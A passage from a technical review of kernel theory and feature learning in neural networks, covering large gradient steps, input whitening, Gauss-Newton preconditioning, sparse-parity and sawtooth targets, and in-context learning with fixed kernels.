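- With a step of order √N, each weight vector moves by an amount comparable to its length, as in the maximal update parameterization. For some targets, the test error then falls below the limit for fixed kernels.

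Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, described the kernel that results from a large step. On average over the training data, the new first-layer weights have approximately a normal distribution with a covariance proportional to I + bββᵀ. The kernel of the hidden activations becomes

K_1(x, x′) = K_0((I + bββᵀ)^½ x, (I + bββᵀ)^½ x′),

apart from a constant scale, where K_0 is the kernel before the step. One large step thus has the same effect on the kernel as stretching the inputs along the target direction. Feature learning gives isotropic inputs the kind of aligned spike that already helps a fixed kernel. For a step of size D^ζ, with ζ between ½ and 1, the stretch b grows as D^(2ζ−1).

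For ReLU units, the step raises the eigenvalue of the linear function β·x and leaves the eigenvalues of linear functions in directions perpendicular to β almost unchanged. It also mixes a quadratic function of β·x into the kernel's top eigenfunction. In a simulation with 300 input dimensions, Lobo and colleagues compared a trained network with 400 hidden units to regression with the stretched kernel. The kernel had an advantage at small sample sizes because its formula contains the true β, but the network's test error approached the kernel's as the number of examples grew.

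This difference is not visible in the average over datasets. In a single run, the kernel stretches along Xᵀy. For a linear target and isotropic inputs, the cosine of the angle between Xᵀy and β is about 1/√(1 + D/P), so the angle is about 45° when D = P and 60° when D = 3P. For a linear kernel with D = 3P, the test error formula gives a relative error of 67% without any stretch. With b = 20, the error is 50% for a stretch at 60° to β and 1% for a stretch exactly along β.

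Both analyses assume isotropic inputs. With a general covariance Σ, Xᵀy points on average along Σβ, and on natural images Σβ can be almost perpendicular to β. One large gradient step would then mostly stretch the kernel along directions that already have high variance.

### What whitening removes

Whitening makes the kernel settle early, but it also discards information. Wadia and Duckworth proved this loss for any network with a fully connected first layer whose weights start with the same distribution in every direction.

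Let X now have the training inputs as its columns, let Z = WX be the first-layer outputs before any nonlinearity, and let E be the loss. A gradient step of size η changes W by −η(∂E/∂Z)Xᵀ. This changes the first-layer outputs by −η(∂E/∂Z)XᵀX on the training set and by −η(∂E/∂Z)Xᵀx on a new input x. Because the distribution of the initial weights is rotationally invariant, the distribution of the initial outputs also depends only on inner products between inputs. The distribution of the network's predictions therefore depends on the inputs only through their inner products, whatever the loss and the later layers.

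If the number of training inputs P is at most the input dimension D, whitening with the training inputs turns XᵀX into the identity matrix. The trained weights of all later layers then have the same distribution for any set of images with the same labels. The only remaining information about the inputs is in Xᵀx, the inner products between a new input x and the training inputs. The first-layer output on x is its initial value plus the sum of the changes in the first-layer outputs on the training inputs, each weighted by x_i·x. The network can generalize only through this linear interpolation. If the training and test inputs are whitened together and total at most D, these inner products are also zero, and the network does no better than chance on the test inputs.

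A fixed rotation-invariant kernel loses information in the same way. Its kernel matrix on the whitened training inputs has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere off it. For labels that average to zero, kernel regression then predicts at x by adding up the labels, each weighted by K(x, x_i).

Whitening removes less when the number of examples P exceeds the input dimension D. Wadia and Duckworth count how many numbers are enough to describe everything about the inputs that affects the trained network. For P well above D, the count is PD − (D² − D)/2 for raw inputs and at most (P − D)D for whitened ones. Whitening therefore removes about a third of these numbers at P = 2D and about 5% at P = 10D. The count does not measure how useful the removed numbers were.

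In linear regression, how much whitening raises test error can depend on when training stops. If the number of examples P is at most the input dimension D, whitening with the training inputs doesn't change the final function, because the minimum-norm solution is the same function on raw and whitened inputs. But it does change the course of training. Suppose the target lies along a direction of variance 9, and a direction of variance 1 carries only noise. On raw inputs, gradient flow has fitted 95% of the first direction and 28% of the second at time 1/3. On whitened inputs, the two directions reach 95% together, so early stopping no longer filters out the noise. Wadia and Duckworth describe this mechanism for P > D, where whitening also leaves the final function unchanged.

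Their experiments agree with the theory and extend beyond its assumptions:

- Linear models and three-layer fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 performed at chance when Wadia and Duckworth whitened training and test images together and the dataset was smaller than the input dimension.
- Whitening with the training images alone gave consistently worse results than no whitening. For the fully connected networks, a gap of 20% remained at the largest dataset size, about ten times the input dimension.
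- A wide ResNet also lost accuracy, although its first layer is convolutional and its starting weights do not meet the theorem's condition. Its accuracy began to recover before the number of examples reached the input dimension, possibly because the architecture already encodes some of the structure of images.
- Whitening cut the number of epochs that the fully connected networks needed to reach a fixed training accuracy by up to two orders of magnitude.

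The whitened CIFAR-10 networks that match their final kernels most closely were trained on 1,000 to 3,000 images, each with 3,072 dimensions. By this theorem, fully connected networks in that range can generalize only by interpolation, so a close match with the final kernel does not indicate good test accuracy.

### Preconditioning

Second-order optimizers multiply the gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix, a step called preconditioning. In linear regression, the curvature matrix is the input covariance, and Wadia and Duckworth show that Newton's method on raw inputs gives the same predictions at every step as gradient descent on whitened inputs. The same argument applies to very wide networks, which are nearly linear in their parameters. The number of parameters then replaces the input dimension D, so the condition P ≤ D, where P is the number of training examples, holds for much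 larger datasets.

The tangent kernel gives a short derivation. With the Gauss-Newton method, which builds the curvature matrix from the gradients of the outputs, a lazy network obeys

df(x)/dt = k(x) K⁻¹ (y − f).

The errors on all training examples shrink as e^(−t), whatever the eigenvalues of K. If the untrained output is zero, the function at time t is 1 − e^(−t) times the kernel regression solution. Stopping early then scales down the final function without favouring the components with large eigenvalues.

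In practice, optimizers regularize the curvature matrix. Wadia and Duckworth used the preconditioner ((1 − m)B + mI)⁻¹, where B is the Gauss-Newton matrix and m runs from 0 for pure Gauss-Newton to 1 for gradient descent. A direction with curvature b then trains at speed b/((1 − m)b + m). For m = 0.5, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 give speeds of about 2, 1 and 0.02. The fastest direction trains 100 times as fast as the slowest, compared with 10,000 times for gradient descent and equal speeds for pure Gauss-Newton. Directions with curvature above m/(1 − m) train at similar speeds, while below it, directions with lower curvature still train more slowly.

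Wadia and Duckworth tested this on a small convolutional network with 10,240 unwhitened CIFAR-10 images. Pure Gauss-Newton, which equalizes all directions, reached its lowest validation loss in about a hundredth of the steps gradient descent needed, but had a higher test loss. With m near 0.5, which equalizes only the strongest directions, the method was still faster than gradient descent and had a lower test loss. The result comes from one small network and one dataset, and the best m presumably depends on how the target is spread over the directions, as in the example with variances 10 and 0.1.

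Preconditioning the first layer alone would also change the direction of a large first step. Multiplying Σβ by Σ⁻¹ gives β, so the hidden units would turn towards the target direction instead of the high-variance directions. With fewer examples than dimensions, the sample covariance has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse, its usual substitute, gives the minimum-norm solution of linear regression, which is only an estimate of β, so the preconditioned step can align with β no better than this estimate does.

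### Sparse parity and smooth targets

Covariance alone does not determine whether a kernel or a network has lower test error. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) compares the two on inputs with equal variance in every direction, where only the target can make a difference.

On smooth targets, kernel regression with the initial tangent kernel generally did as well as a network or better. For the targets cos(kπz) with k from 1 to 5, the errors of both the kernel and the network fell steadily as the number of examples grew. At 5,000 examples, the kernel's error was about 10⁻¹¹ and that of a network with 2,048 units was about 10⁻⁷. The network did better at 50 examples and k = 1.

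Sparse parity gives the opposite result. The inputs are lists of D numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of them. The one-step analyses exclude this target because they require a linear part, which a product of several coordinates lacks. The table shows the test errors of kernel regression and of a two-layer ReLU network with 512 units, trained with Adam and a little weight decay. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

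| D | k | Examples | Kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

Ganguli and Constantinescu describe the kernel as staying at the baseline throughout, but its error of 0.76 is a clear improvement. The number of eigenfunctions explains this improvement. For D = 30, there are 4,526 products of at most three coordinates, and the kernel starts to learn a product of three once it has about that many examples. For k = 4, there are 31,931 products of at most four coordinates, which is more than the number of examples in any dataset in the experiment. But 31,931 is also well below the D^k = 810,000 examples that Ganguli and Constantinescu say the kernel needs, so a somewhat larger experiment could probably have shown the kernel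 partly catching up.

Their main theorem concerns a sawtooth function on a circle, which a network with L layers of two units can represent although it has 2^(L−1) peaks. They prove that the kernel needs on the order of 4^L examples to learn this function, while the best possible method needs at most about L⁴. The proof applies a worst-case bound for all functions of a given size to this one function. Counting eigenfunctions suggests that the kernel needs about 2^L examples, the number of waves on the circle with a frequency no higher than the sawtooth's, which is still exponential in depth. Gradient descent did not achieve the smaller requirement in their experiments, where every network trained on a sawtooth of depth greater than about five did no better than predicting the mean.

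Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found a similar dependence on the task. Networks outperformed their tangent kernels by orders of magnitude with more than about 1,000 examples on staircase functions, such as x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, and on other targets that depend on a few directions. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet and its kernel had similar learning curves up to about 10,000 examples.

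How much the kernel changed did not predict the benefit. Göring and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with randomly shuffled labels, and the kernel changed about equally with both. On staircase functions, the kernel changed more with true labels, but the difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, while the test error stayed about the same. Some of this mismatch may come from their centered similarity score, which can miss feature learning. The result with shuffled labels still shows that a large change in the kernel is not evidence of useful features.

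### In-context learning with a fixed kernel

A language model learns in context when it infers a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) showed that a fixed kernel can do this for linear regression. Each input consists of C pairs (x_i, y_i) and one more vector x. A hidden vector b defines the task. Each y_i equals b·x_i plus noise, and the model has to predict b·x. The training data contain only T different tasks.

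A model can learn a memorizing solution or a generalizing one. The memorizing solution averages the T training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs in the input, and has the lowest possible error on the training tasks. The generalizing solution performs ridge regression on the pairs, which also works for new tasks. Training favours memorization, so it is surprising that these models ever handle new tasks.

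As the number of examples grows, the error on new tasks falls, reaches a minimum and rises again because of the order in which the kernel learns its eigenfunctions. The degree-one component, which it learns first, predicts with the average of the training tasks. The most important degree-three component is, apart from a correction for that average, proportional to (∑_i y_i x_i)·x. For isotropic inputs and a long context, ∑_i x_i x_iᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity, so ∑_i y_i x_i is close to a multiple of b and this component approximates the generalizing solution. Components of higher degree add the details that identify individual training tasks.

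Learning the degree-three component takes about C²D²/2 examples, which is 7,200 for a context of C = 15 pairs in D = 8 dimensions. This component captures only a fraction C/(C + D + 1) of the generalizing solution, or 63% in this case. Turnbull and Simon also trained a network with fixed random features on only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction. The network generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and had not started to memorize after a billion examples. Anisotropic inputs x are equivalent to whitened inputs with anisotropic tasks.

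Turnbull and Simon acknowledge that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. They trained 12-layer transformers, which do learn features, on 256 tasks and varied the fourth-order statistics of the task vectors. When the task vectors were ordinary Gaussian draws, the transformers first generalized and then memorized. When the fourth-order statistics exactly matched those of a Gaussian distribution, the transformers kept generalizing throughout training. The order that the kernel theory predicts also appears in networks whose kernels change, at least for linear tasks with Gaussian inputs.
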